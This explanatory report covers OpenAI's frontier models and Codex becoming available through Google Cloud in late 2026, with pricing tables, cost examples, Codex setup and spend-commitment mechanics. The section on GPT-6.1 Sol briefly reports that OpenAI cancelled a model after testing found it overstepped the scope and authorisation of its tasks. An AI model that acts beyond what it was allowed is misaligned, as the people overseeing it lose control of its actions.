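# OpenAI models and Codex on Google Cloud: the October 2026 announcement

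## The announcement of 21 October 2026

On 21 October 2026, OpenAI and Google Cloud announced that Google Cloud would sell OpenAI's most capable AI models, known as frontier models. OpenAI develops ChatGPT, and Google Cloud is the part of Google that rents computing to other organisations. The models would join Model Garden, Google Cloud's catalogue of AI models, and customers would pay for them through Google Cloud Marketplace, its shop for other companies' products. The agreement also covered Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

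Google and OpenAI are rivals, since Google sells its own Gemini models to the same businesses that OpenAI is after. *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (Fried, 2026) pointed out that the agreement extended OpenAI's reach to customers of all three major US cloud providers, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft had held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's models until April 2026. *OpenAI brings latest AI models, Codex coding agent to Amazon Bedrock* (Sophia, 2026) reported that OpenAI loosened its ties to Microsoft, its long-time backer, that month. Google opened only a private preview in October. The preview was by invitation and, according to *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (EconoTimes, 2026), excluded production use.

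### Clouds, catalogues and marketplaces

A cloud provider owns data centres and rents customers bare machines by the hour, storage, databases that it runs for them, and access to AI models. Many large companies keep most of their software and data on rented machines, often under multi-year contracts.

Software reaches a model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. The customer's program sends text, a machine in a data centre runs the model on it, and the answer comes back. Running the model this way is called inference, and the customer usually pays by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. The company that trained the model does not have to own the machine or bill the customer, so a cloud provider can act as the seller.

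Model Garden is Google Cloud's catalogue of the models it can supply. It is part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google's platform for building and running AI applications, which replaced the older Vertex AI in April 2026. Morange, in *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month*, gave the number of models on the platform as more than 200, including Google's own, other companies' and open models. The models in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for October and November 2026 include Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, Grok 4.7 from xAI, a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, three Muse models from Meta and AlphaGenome, which works on DNA sequences.

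Google runs some of these models as a managed service, so the customer only sends requests. Customers can deploy others on machines they rent. A few OpenAI models were already in the catalogue, with both options available. Google Cloud's documentation page *OpenAI models* lists gpt-oss 120B and gpt-oss 20B, whose trained parameters OpenAI has published for anyone to download. The larger model's Apache 2.0 licence lets any company host it, so Google needed no sales agreement to offer it. The new part of the October announcement was OpenAI's frontier models. OpenAI does not publish their parameters, so a cloud provider can offer them only under an agreement with OpenAI.

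Developers find a model in Model Garden and learn there how to call it, but their company buys it through Google Cloud Marketplace, and the charge appears on its ordinary Google Cloud bill. Anthropic's Claude is one example. Anthropic launched a new version of its service on Google Cloud the day after the OpenAI announcement. According to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026), customers subscribe through Marketplace and then identify themselves with their Google Cloud credentials, without a separate key from Anthropic. Google does not necessarily operate the models it bills for. Anthropic runs the new version of Claude itself, while Google runs an older one.

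### Codex

Codex is an agent, a program that gives a model a task and a set of tools and lets it work through many steps. If a developer asks it to fix a bug, for example, the model reads the relevant files, proposes a change, has Codex run the tests, and tries again if they fail. OpenAI and Google call this kind of task an agentic workflow, in contrast to a single question with a single answer.

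Developers can use Codex from a command line (Codex CLI) or a desktop application, among other interfaces. The program runs on the developer's computer, but the model is far too large to run there, so at each step the program sends a request to a data centre and waits for the reply. One fix may take dozens of requests. Whoever runs the model, which is OpenAI unless a cloud provider is involved, therefore handles a good deal of source code from the developer's company and earns money from every step.

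### Why buy a model from someone other than its developer

To use a model bought directly from OpenAI, a bank that keeps its customer records on Google Cloud has to approve a new supplier, negotiate a contract, review OpenAI's security and find a permitted way to send the records outside Google's systems. If the bank buys the same model from Google, much of that work is already done.

OpenAI (2026) gave this reason itself when it announced a similar arrangement with Oracle in June, writing that companies often want to bring in AI through purchasing and oversight procedures they already trust. DataCenterNews US, reporting on the Oracle arrangement, added that a company with an existing cloud contract can try out AI projects with money it has already set aside. Many large customers have promised to spend a fixed sum with their cloud provider over a fixed period, usually for a discount, and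 a purchase that counts towards that sum needs no new budget line.

Many of Google's customers want to use OpenAI's models without moving their data, Mike Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fried. Matt Garman, Amazon's cloud chief, made a similar point in April about Amazon's own OpenAI offer, saying that customers had long wanted to run OpenAI's models where their applications and data already were. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) cites security, reliable operation and control of data as reasons to buy.

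Garman, Amazon and OpenAI all had something to sell, and the size of the effect is unclear because, as Fried noted, neither Amazon nor OpenAI had published a figure for the extra business their arrangement had brought in. Even with a single bill, the customer still has to make the harder part of the decision. Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* that a buyer still has to find out how each model performs on the company's own tasks, what steady use will cost, who inside the company can access the information and what happens to it after the model has answered.

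### The two posts side by side

OpenAI and Google each announced the deal in a post on 21 October. OpenAI titled its post *OpenAI models are coming to Google Cloud*. In Google's post, on the Google Cloud blog, Michael Gerstenhaber, who runs product management for Gemini at Google Cloud, told customers they could choose and switch between models according to performance, response time and cost. The posts agree on the outline of the deal, but Google's terms, as Pogorelec and Digital Matters reported them, are more specific on most points.

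| | OpenAI's post | Google's post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | OpenAI's "frontier models" | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Codex | "Codex agentic workflows" in Model Garden | Codex CLI and the desktop application connect to Google for inference |
| Purchase | Model Garden, with payment through Marketplace | Marketplace, on a single Google Cloud invoice |
| Existing spend commitments | Purchases count towards them | Purchases count towards them, and towards Flexible Savings Plans (lower token prices for a monthly commitment) |
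| Data | Google Cloud's access controls and data governance | Prompts and outputs stay within the customer's data boundary and do not train foundation models; further protections "coming soon" |
| Stage | General availability planned "in the coming weeks"; a form for requesting access | Private preview for selected enterprise customers, starting at once |
| Later additions | Antigravity and "the Gemini Agent" | Antigravity and "Gemini for business" |
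| Other clouds | Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner | Google is the only hyperscale cloud with Gemini, Claude and GPT |

OpenAI wrote about what customers "will be able to" do, while Google described a rollout already under way to a small group. Both were accurate, because general availability, the stage at which any eligible customer can use a product in production, was still to come. Press coverage differed in the same way. KSL's *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud* (2026) said to expect the models in the coming weeks, while Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported them as already available. KSL's version was correct for nearly every Google Cloud customer that day.

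OpenAI and Google described the Codex arrangement slightly differently. OpenAI's wording, that Codex workflows were coming "into" Model Garden, could suggest that Google would host the whole agent. Google said more concretely that developers would keep using the Codex programs on their own computers and send the model requests to Google Cloud for processing.

The last row of the table shows what each company wanted its own audience to hear. OpenAI still depends on Microsoft and included a sentence about it. *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden* (2026), a news site's close rendering of the post, places that sentence at the very end. Google wanted to distinguish itself from Amazon and Microsoft. The word "hyperscale" in its claim refers to the few providers with very large networks of data centres. Morange repeated the claim in Google's monthly recap as access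 to "all three leading closed source LLMs" (large language models whose developers do not publish them). The claim is narrower than it sounds, because Amazon also sells Claude and OpenAI's models and lacks only Gemini, which Google makes itself. In October, Google's access to OpenAI's models was also limited to a private preview.

### What the executives said

OpenAI's post included a statement from each company. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, called Google Cloud a leading platform for people who build AI agents and write software. He described the partnership as a step towards "making our most capable models and Codex available where customers are already building". Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud, said that Google wanted to give customers a broad selection of models, including OpenAI's, so that they could "choose the right model for any given job" and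 get better quality at lower cost.

Brockman talked about reach, while Kurian talked about selection and presented OpenAI as one of several suppliers. Neither gave a number or a date. Leone told Fried that he saw the deal as a sign of Google's confidence in Gemini, which now had to win customers with OpenAI's models offered alongside it. He also doubted that the deal would hurt Google much, since a customer who picks an OpenAI model still pays Google for the platform, data services and security.

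Pogorelec also quoted a statement from a customer, Box, which stores and manages business documents. Yashodha Bhavnani, who heads AI products there, said that Box would be able to offer its own customers OpenAI's models together with Google Cloud's security and compliance features. Bhavnani, like OpenAI, used the future tense. Box would use the models inside a product that it sells to other companies, and the models would read those companies' documents.

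### "Gemini Agent" and "Gemini for business"

Both companies said that OpenAI's models would later appear in Google Antigravity, Google's software development environment built around AI agents, and in a second product. OpenAI called that product "the Gemini Agent" in its post, while Google called it "Gemini for business" in its own.

Google does have a product called Gemini agent, with a small "a". *Gemini at Work 2026* (Kurian, 2026) introduced it on 8 October, thirteen days before the OpenAI announcement. An employee gives it a goal, and it carries out the steps across Google Workspace, Slack and Microsoft 365, handing parts of the work to specialised sub-agents. *Google Cloud announces 'Gemini agent' as 'universal agent for work'* (Li, 2026) reported that it was for enterprise customers, and *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (Sood, 2026) reported that this product,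 too, was open to them only in a private preview.

The agent routes each task to a suitable model while controlling costs, according to MediaPost's *Google Launches AI Agent For Enterprise Workflows* (2026). This is why another company's models would be useful there. With OpenAI's models on the list, the agent could presumably send a task to one of them without the employee choosing or noticing, though neither company described how that would work.

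The two names probably refer to the same plan. In Google's October recap, Morange described a sister product, Gemini for government services, as the way Google was bringing the Gemini agent to public agencies. If Google followed the same pattern for companies, "Gemini for business" is the package and the Gemini agent is its main part. Neither post confirmed this, and the difference could matter to a customer, because a promise about the package might cover other features as well as the agent's work. Both products are separate from the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, where developers in the preview could already call OpenAI's models from their own software. OpenAI wrote that the additions to Antigravity and the Gemini product would come "soon", and Google gave no date.

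## GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in Model Garden

The three OpenAI models in Google's private preview differ widely in price. According to Pogorelec, Google positions GPT-6 Astra for demanding work, GPT-6.1 Sol for professional tasks at lower cost, and GPT-6 Luna for everyday use that needs fast responses. The table shows OpenAI's prices for customers who buy from it directly. The Astra and Luna prices come from OpenAI's price list, and the Sol prices come from Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

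| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released | 3 September 2026 | 29 September 2026 | September 2026 |
| Google's suggested use | Demanding work | Professional tasks at lower cost | Fast everyday use |
| Input, per million tokens | $10.00 | $2.00 | $0.10 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Output, per million tokens | $50.00 | $10.00 | $0.50 |

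Input is the text the customer's program sends, and output is the text the model writes. Cached input is text the model has already processed in a recent request, such as instructions that an application repeats every time. OpenAI charges much less for cached input.

### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra, Greg Brockman called it a "generational leap" and said people might eventually see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's technical documentation, *GPT-6 Astra*, is more restrained and recommends the model for complex reasoning, coding, computer use, research and document writing.

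Astra's context window, the most text it can handle in one request, is 1,050,000 tokens, or nearly 800,000 words. That includes up to 922,000 tokens of input and up to 128,000 of output. The model accepts text and images but writes only text.

If a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the entire request. The input for a 272,000-token prompt therefore costs $2.72, while the input for a 273,000-token prompt costs $5.46. The largest possible request costs about $28 without caching. The higher rates matter most for agents, which often send the accumulated record of their work back to the model at every step.

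OpenAI used the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark to test how well Astra operates a computer. It reported that Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The times come from simulations, so customers' actual times could differ.

Another OpenAI test measures whether a model can find eight items, or "needles", in a long text, since a model can overlook details even when the whole text fits in its context window. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows new models on his blog, reports that Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of up to a million.

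Willison also quoted results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which were less flattering than OpenAI's own. On the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, Astra scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On its index for coding agents, Astra at its highest effort setting beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 2 points at about the same cost. A company choosing from Google's catalogue would therefore have had good reason to test Astra against Claude before paying for it, especially for general work.

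### GPT-6.1 Sol

Google's list mixes two generations because OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal testing had found that the model fell short on staying within the scope and authorisation of its tasks. OpenAI announced the cancellation the day before its DevDay event in September and launched GPT-6.1 Sol there without it, as Riley (2026) recounted in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work and GPT-6.2 Sol*. When Google opened its preview three weeks later, GPT-6 Astra was still the most capable OpenAI model it could offer.

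GPT-6.1 Sol costs a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra for both input and output. Its input and output prices are the same as those of its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI cut the price of cached input from 20 to 10 cents per million tokens. This lowers costs for applications that repeatedly send the same long instructions or documents.

Sol's limits are probably the same as Astra's. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens and an output limit of 128,000 tokens for Sol's direct successor, and Astra has the same limits.

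### GPT-6 Luna

Luna costs exactly a hundredth as much as Astra. Its input price is $0.10 per million tokens, which doubles for prompts long enough to incur the surcharge. LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI*, a model directory, lists a context window of 1.05 million tokens and support for reasoning and tool use.

Luna can accept about as much text as Astra, but it is less capable, and how much less depends on the task. Luna could plausibly sort messages into ten categories, and the customer can easily check the results. Using it to decide whether a disputed insurance claim is valid is riskier.

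### Dividing the work between Luna and Astra

Pogorelec gives the example of a customer-service assistant that uses a fast, inexpensive model to sort incoming messages and a more capable one to investigate complex complaints. The saving from splitting the work this way is easy to calculate.

Suppose a company receives a million messages a month. Each takes 1,000 tokens of input (the message, some instructions and the customer's record) and 200 tokens of output. The company sends 90% to Luna and 10% to Astra.

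Luna then processes 900 million input tokens for $90 and writes 180 million output tokens for another $90. Astra processes 100 million input tokens for $1,000 and writes 20 million output tokens for another $1,000. The monthly bill is $2,180, whereas using Astra alone would cost $20,000.

| Who answers | Monthly cost at OpenAI's list prices |
| --- | --- |
| Astra answers everything | $20,000 |
| Sol answers everything | $4,000 |
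| Luna answers 90%, Astra 10% | $2,180 |
| Luna answers 90%, Sol 10% | $580 |
| Luna answers everything | $200 |

The mixed system costs 10.9% as much as Astra alone. Luna costs a hundredth as much as Astra for both input and output, so this percentage stays the same if all messages get longer or shorter by the same proportion. But it assumes that the difficult messages are no longer than the easy ones, which is optimistic. If each complaint that goes to Astra needs five times as many tokens as an easy message, the mixed system costs $10,180 and Astra alone costs $28,000, which raises the percentage to 36%.

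Astra accounts for more than 90% of the $2,180 bill, so the share of messages sent to Astra affects the total far more than anything the company does with Luna. If that share rises from 10% to 20%, the bill rises to $4,160, and using Sol for every message would be slightly cheaper. Using Luna to route every message adds only about $20 a month, even if its routing outputs are as long as full replies.

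These sums leave out the cost of mistakes. Astra costs two cents per message here, and a wrong answer from Luna that an employee has to resolve by phone will cost much more. A company would want to know how often this happens before settling on 90%.

Google Cloud customers may also pay different prices. Google does not appear to have published its own prices for the three models, so the best guide is what other sellers charge. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) showed Amazon and Microsoft charging the same as OpenAI for a newer model, plus 10% for processing in a particular region. OpenAI also adds 10% for regional processing. Google will probably charge similar prices, but a company planning a budget in October could not rely on that.

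### Downloadable weights and closed models

Google Cloud has supported OpenAI models since 2025, according to EconoTimes in *Google Cloud Adds Three OpenAI Models in Private Preview* (2026). Unlike those earlier gpt-oss models, Astra, Sol and Luna are closed, so customers cannot download their weights.

A company that has downloaded a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run the model on its own machines, train it further, move it to another cloud or keep using it for years after the developer stops supporting it. Google Cloud says the smaller gpt-oss model can run on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory, which is about what an ordinary laptop has.

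Model Garden saves customers some of the work of setting up a model they host themselves. *Announcing support for the Inkling model family on Google Cloud* describes the process for another set of self-hosted models. The customer deploys the model on rented machines and can connect it to a private network, so that requests never cross the public internet. When no requests are coming in, the system can shut down every machine running the model.

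The customer pays for these machines but not for the model itself, according to Google Cloud's *Models supported by Model Garden*. A rented machine costs the same per hour however many requests it answers, so this arrangement suits a company with heavy, steady use and engineers who know how to run models. For a few requests a day, paying by the token is usually cheaper.

Customers of a closed model never receive its weights, so they cannot copy the model or take it elsewhere. The weights are presumably on machines in Google's data centres, since Google Cloud processes the requests from Codex. OpenAI also does not offer fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) for Astra.

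Customers accept these limits because the closed models are much better than the open ones. Google Cloud compared the smaller gpt-oss model in its documentation to o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that was several generations old by October 2026.

### GPT-6.2, four weeks later

On 17 November, 27 days after the announcement, OpenAI released successors to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, but not to GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. The price of cached input fell 60%, from $1 to $0.40 per million tokens. GPT-6.2 Sol costs the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, at $2 for input and $10 for output.

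The new models also need fewer tokens for the same work, according to OpenAI. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks with many steps, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. According to Newsroom America, GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's new everyday model, outscored GPT-6 Astra on an evaluation called LifeVal at about a seventh of the cost. That result matters more to a customer choosing from the three models in Google's preview, because GPT-6 Astra is the best of them.

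However, a lower price per token does not guarantee a lower bill. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol*, had both versions of Astra draw a pelican riding a bicycle at several effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. At the "high" setting, the drawing cost about 12 cents with the new model and 18 cents with the old one. At the maximum setting, it cost 89 cents with the new model and 63 cents with the old one. One drawing is a tiny sample, but it shows that a change of setting can outweigh a 20% price cut.

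In the customer-service example, replacing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra would reduce the monthly bill from $2,180 to $1,780 if the number of tokens stayed the same. Willison noted that GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same as Claude Fable 5.2, which went on general sale in Model Garden on 9 November. At OpenAI's list price, GPT-6 Astra, the older version in Google's preview, costs 25% more per token than Claude Fable 5.2.

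Google does not appear to have said whether it will offer either GPT-6.2 model. Google Cloud's release notes for the platform contain no entry for them up to 23 November, but this is weak evidence, since the notes also omit the three models in the private preview. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the models as available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and OpenAI's own API. The October announcement does not settle whether Google's customers will get them. In it, OpenAI promised those customers its "frontier models", a term that would naturally include new ones, without naming any, while Google named three.

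ModelIndex.ai listed GPT-6.2 Astra at Amazon and Microsoft on 18 November, almost immediately after its release. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) had announced the previous Astra model five days after that model's release. If Google adds the GPT-6.2 models, customers in the preview can switch by changing the model's name in their requests. Repeating their tests will be harder, but they will need to do so because results from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol may not hold for the newer models.

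## Codex on Google Cloud, and OpenAI models in Google's Antigravity

In the private preview, Google Cloud processes the model requests while Codex itself stays on the developer's computer, Pogorelec reported. The phrase "Codex agentic workflows" in OpenAI's post could suggest a broader arrangement.

OpenAI calls Codex a "coding harness", meaning the program around a model. The model can only write commands, such as one to open a file or run a test, and Codex runs them. Because the model and Codex are separate, a customer can change where the model runs and keep using the same Codex program.

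### Fixing a failing test, step by step

Suppose a developer at an online shop has a function that should take 10% off an order, so that a $20 order costs $18. The function returns the discount, $2, instead of the reduced price, so a test fails. The developer opens Codex in the code's folder and asks it to find and fix the cause.

Codex puts together a request on the developer's computer, containing its standing instructions, a description of its tools and the sentence the developer typed. Codex sends this to Google Cloud, where the model replies with a command that runs the test. Codex runs the command on the developer's computer and gets an error message: the test expected 18 and got 2.

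The second request contains everything in the first one, plus the model's reply and the error message. The model replies with a command to read the file that contains the discount function. Codex reads the file and sends its contents to Google in the third request. The model writes a corrected line, and Codex changes the file on the developer's disk. The model then has Codex run the test again. The test passes, and the model writes a short explanation. Since that reply contains no command, Codex stops and shows it to the developer.

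| Request | Sent to Google (billed as input) | Written by the model at Google (billed as output) | Done by Codex on the developer's computer (no token charge) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8,000 tokens: instructions, tools, the developer's sentence | 100 tokens: a command to run the test | Runs the test, which fails |
| 2 | 9,000 tokens: the same, plus the error message | 100 tokens: a command to read the file | Reads the file |
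| 3 | 12,000 tokens: the same, plus the file | 400 tokens: a correction | Changes the file |
| 4 | 12,500 tokens: the same, plus a confirmation | 100 tokens: a command to run the test again | Runs the test, which passes |
| 5 | 13,000 tokens: the same, plus the test result | 200 tokens: an explanation | Shows the explanation |

The token counts are invented, but the pattern is typical of agents. The developer typed one sentence and the model corrected one line, yet the company pays for 54,500 input tokens and 900 output tokens, because each request repeats the earlier ones.

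At OpenAI's list prices, the fix costs about 12 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol if every input token costs the full price, or about 4 cents if the lower cached price applies to the repeated text. With GPT-6 Astra, the figures are 59 and 22 cents.

A company would also want to see which tasks use the most tokens. Google made a log for this generally available on 30 October. It records the model and number of tokens for each request. Google Cloud's release notes list Gemini and Claude models as supported, but not OpenAI's.

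A bad command from a model could delete files on a developer's computer. The safeguards against this are in the harness. In HKU SPACE's *Set up OpenAI ChatGPT Codex with LiteLLM on Amazon ECS*, a walkthrough for a similar arrangement on Amazon's cloud, Codex runs approved tools on the developer's workstation in a sandbox, which restricts what a command can reach. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* also includes a setting for when Codex asks the developer for approval. Sending the model requests to Google should not change either safeguard.

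### The documented setup on Amazon Bedrock

Google does not appear to have published setup instructions for Codex. OpenAI has published them for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's counterpart to Model Garden. Google's instructions will probably be similar.

Codex reads its settings from a text file on the developer's computer. *Codex on Amazon Bedrock Goes GA* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog for Codex users, lists three settings that a developer has to change to switch from OpenAI to Bedrock: the model name, the provider name and the AWS region, which determines where Amazon handles the requests. The developer also needs AWS credentials instead of the usual ChatGPT login or OpenAI key.

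OpenAI warns that the desktop application may not pick up credentials that already work in the command-line version, so the developer may have to save them in a second file and restart the application. In the command-line version, the developer can type "/status" to check the connection.

Codex then sends its requests to Bedrock in the format of OpenAI's Responses API. Amazon runs its own implementation of that API, and OpenAI states that the version it hosts "is not in the request path". In the discount example, the file would go from the developer's computer to Amazon without passing through OpenAI's own API.

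Microsoft's Azure cloud works in much the same way. New Jersey's *Configure Codex*, a guide for the state's engineers, gives settings for both clouds. The Azure settings need a key and the address of the customer's own Azure resource, and they also use the Responses format.

Google has at least part of what it needs for such a connection. On 9 November it began offering Meta's Muse models through an API compatible with OpenAI's Responses API, according to Google Cloud's release notes. Requests to OpenAI's models on Bedrock bypass OpenAI's API, but the Muse offering does not show that requests to the models at Google also bypass OpenAI. Digital Matters noted that neither Google nor OpenAI had said who handles the day-to-day operation of the system that runs the models.

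### Controlling the route across a company

A company that has approved one cloud provider for its code will not want developers to use another. *Codex CLI with Amazon Bedrock* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a settings file that administrators can install on every developer's computer to make Bedrock the required provider. Vaughan's example file also turns off web search. Without such a rule, a developer could presumably sign in with a ChatGPT account and send company code straight to OpenAI.

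Developers could switch by accident because Codex makes switching easy. Those who use the command line can save different settings as named profiles and pick one when they start the program. OpenAI calls profiles experimental and does not support them in its code editor extension.

Some companies will want to route Codex's requests through their own server. In the HKU SPACE walkthrough, Codex sends its requests to a gateway that the company runs on AWS, and the gateway forwards them to Bedrock. Codex refers to the model only by an alias, so the company could presumably change the model behind the alias without reconfiguring developers' computers. But the company also has to pay for the gateway, including a load balancer and a database. Vaughan adds that a different gateway lets developers use Codex with other companies' models, including Claude and Llama.

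In June, Vaughan (2026) counted at least four routes for Codex requests, including OpenAI itself, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. They differ in how developers sign in, which features work, where the data goes and what they cost. Google adds another, which for now has the least public documentation.

### Codex features that the announcement leaves out

Google mentioned only the command line and the desktop application. Amazon's offer is broader, but it also lacks some of what customers get from OpenAI directly.

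| Feature | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud announcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex CLI | Supported | Private preview |
| Codex desktop application | Supported | Private preview |
| Codex extension for code editors | Supported | Not mentioned |
| Codex tasks in OpenAI's cloud | Not supported | Not mentioned |
| Image generation and voice input in Codex | Not supported | Not mentioned |
| ChatGPT Work | Supported | Not mentioned |
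| Hosted agents built on OpenAI's harness | Sold separately as Managed Agents | Not mentioned |

The lack of cloud tasks is probably the most important gap for developers. In a cloud task, Codex works on OpenAI's machines, so developers can turn off their laptops while it runs. OpenAI supplies both the model and the computer that holds the code and runs the tests. Sending only the model requests to Google would leave the code on OpenAI's machines, which many of these customers want to avoid. OpenAI's phrase "agentic workflows" could include cloud tasks, but Google's description covers only programs on the developer's computer. Companies that rely on cloud tasks would be safer assuming that they won't work through Google until OpenAI or Google confirms that they will.

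Google and OpenAI also don't appear to have said whether a ChatGPT seat will be of any use when Codex runs through Google. A seat is one employee's place in a company's ChatGPT subscription, and developers can sign in to Codex with it. On Amazon's Bedrock, customers pay by the token and need no seats, according to Vaughan. If Google does the same, a company that already has seats for 200 developers would pay Google for tokens on top of its ChatGPT subscription. It might then keep some developers on OpenAI's service and move only the teams whose code has to stay with Google.

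ChatGPT Work is another OpenAI application, with plugins that help a model use common business software through a browser. AWS customers can run both it and Codex with GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock. AWS also offers Managed Agents, for companies that want to build their own agents. AWS said in April that this product supplies OpenAI's models and harness together, gives each agent its own identity and logs each action. A Google customer in the preview can build an agent with OpenAI's models through Google's APIs, but would have to supply the harness.

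Google and OpenAI also have not published how they will divide responsibility for support. For Bedrock, OpenAI handles problems with the Codex program, while AWS handles credentials, quotas, billing and failed requests. If Codex stops after the third request in the discount example, with the file half fixed, the developer has to work out whether the program or the model service failed before asking for help.

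### OpenAI models in Antigravity

With Codex, OpenAI supplies the harness and Google runs the model. In Antigravity, OpenAI's models would work inside Google's harness instead.

Antigravity does much the same job as Codex. Developers can use it as a desktop application, from a command line or as an extension in several popular code editors, according to thenote.app's summary of a Google post. Google (2026) emphasises running several agents at once on different phases of a project. For example, one agent might fix the discount function while another writes tests for the checkout page.

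Google has been preparing Antigravity for large companies, connecting it to the Agent Platform in May and adding it to eligible Gemini Enterprise subscriptions in August, as Morange recorded in Google's monthly recaps. Administrators can set a budget for each project, and developers draw on a shared allowance, so they can use tokens their colleagues don't need.

If OpenAI's models come to Antigravity, fixing the discount bug would take roughly the same steps as before. The main difference is that Google would write the standing instructions, choose the tools and decide when the program asks for approval. These choices affect how well a model works, and OpenAI develops Codex together with its own models, while Google has to make Antigravity work with models from several companies. A company that has tested GPT-6 Astra in Codex would therefore need to test it again in Antigravity.

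Antigravity already offered other companies' models. A few hours before the OpenAI announcement, GadgetBond's *Google Antigravity adds Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reported that both models were available to eligible Google Cloud customers. Morange described Opus as the model for complex work and Sonnet as faster and cheaper. Google has therefore already solved the basic technical problem of running a competitor's model in its harness.

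Some developers had wanted OpenAI's models in Antigravity for a while. One user asked for an older OpenAI coding model in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Antigravity is falling behind without GPT 5.3 Codex support*, and called Antigravity a "Google-only echo chamber". A reply pointed out that Google owns a stake in Anthropic, whereas OpenAI is a competitor. One thread is weak evidence of overall demand, but the reply offers a plausible reason why Antigravity supported Claude before OpenAI's models.

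*OpenAI GPT models are coming to Google Antigravity 'soon'* (Schoon, 2026) noted that OpenAI gave the timing as "soon" for Antigravity but "in the coming weeks" for the cloud service. Neither company said which models Antigravity would get, or whether individual developers would get them as well as businesses.

OpenAI's models do not appear to have arrived in Antigravity by late November. Morange's October recap lists Claude as available in Antigravity and mentions OpenAI's models only as an addition to Google Cloud. Google Cloud's release notes up to 23 November also have no entry for an Antigravity launch, but they mainly cover the Agent Platform and might not have included one.

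### OpenAI models in Gemini for office work

The promise for the Gemini agent, which Google calls "Gemini for business", concerns employees who mostly do not write code. Google has not said what an OpenAI model would do there, but its existing Gemini Enterprise app gives some idea. Employees use that app to find, build, share and run agents. Morange's recap for April describes its main features.

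An accounts department could use the app's Agent Designer to build an agent that compares invoices with payments every month. Agent Designer shows the agent's steps as a flowchart, so nobody has to write code. The agent works on its own in a sandbox in Google's cloud. If a payment matches no invoice, a notice appears in the employee's inbox under "Needs your input".

An OpenAI model could make the comparisons in such an agent. Google would run both the harness and the agent's tools in its cloud, whereas Codex uses the developer's computer. The result would also be harder to check than in the discount example, where a test shows at once whether the function returns $18. An accountant may not notice a wrongly matched payment for months, so the department would want to know which model did the work and whether Google had changed it since the last check.

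OpenAI presented the addition as giving companies a choice of models. If that means an administrator or employee picks a model from a menu, instead of the Gemini agent routing automatically, mistakes will be easier to trace to a particular model.

This addition does not appear to have arrived by late November either. In the meantime, programmers at a company in the preview could build a similar agent on the Agent Platform, but only for internal testing.

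## Paying from an existing Google Cloud spend commitment

Companies that buy OpenAI's models through Google Cloud will be able to count the cost toward their existing spending commitments. This will make the models effectively free for some companies for a while, but save others nothing.

### How a spend commitment works

In a spend commitment, a customer promises to spend a certain amount with a cloud provider, and the provider takes a percentage off the customer's bills for as long as the agreement lasts. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes these agreements in its *Committed spend agreements working paper* (2024), which was part of its investigation of the cloud market.

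Suppose a company commits to spending $10 million on Google Cloud. Every eligible purchase, such as a month of storage, draws down the commitment, meaning it reduces the amount the company still has to spend.

The company has to choose the amount before it knows what it will need. If business slows or its engineers find a way to run the same software on fewer machines, it may end the period with part of the money unspent. The CMA noted that Amazon and Microsoft have measures for customers who fall short. Google's terms may differ from contract to contract, but the simplest rule is that the customer pays the difference. Under that rule, a company that promised $10 million and used $8.5 million would pay another $1.5 million and get nothing for it.

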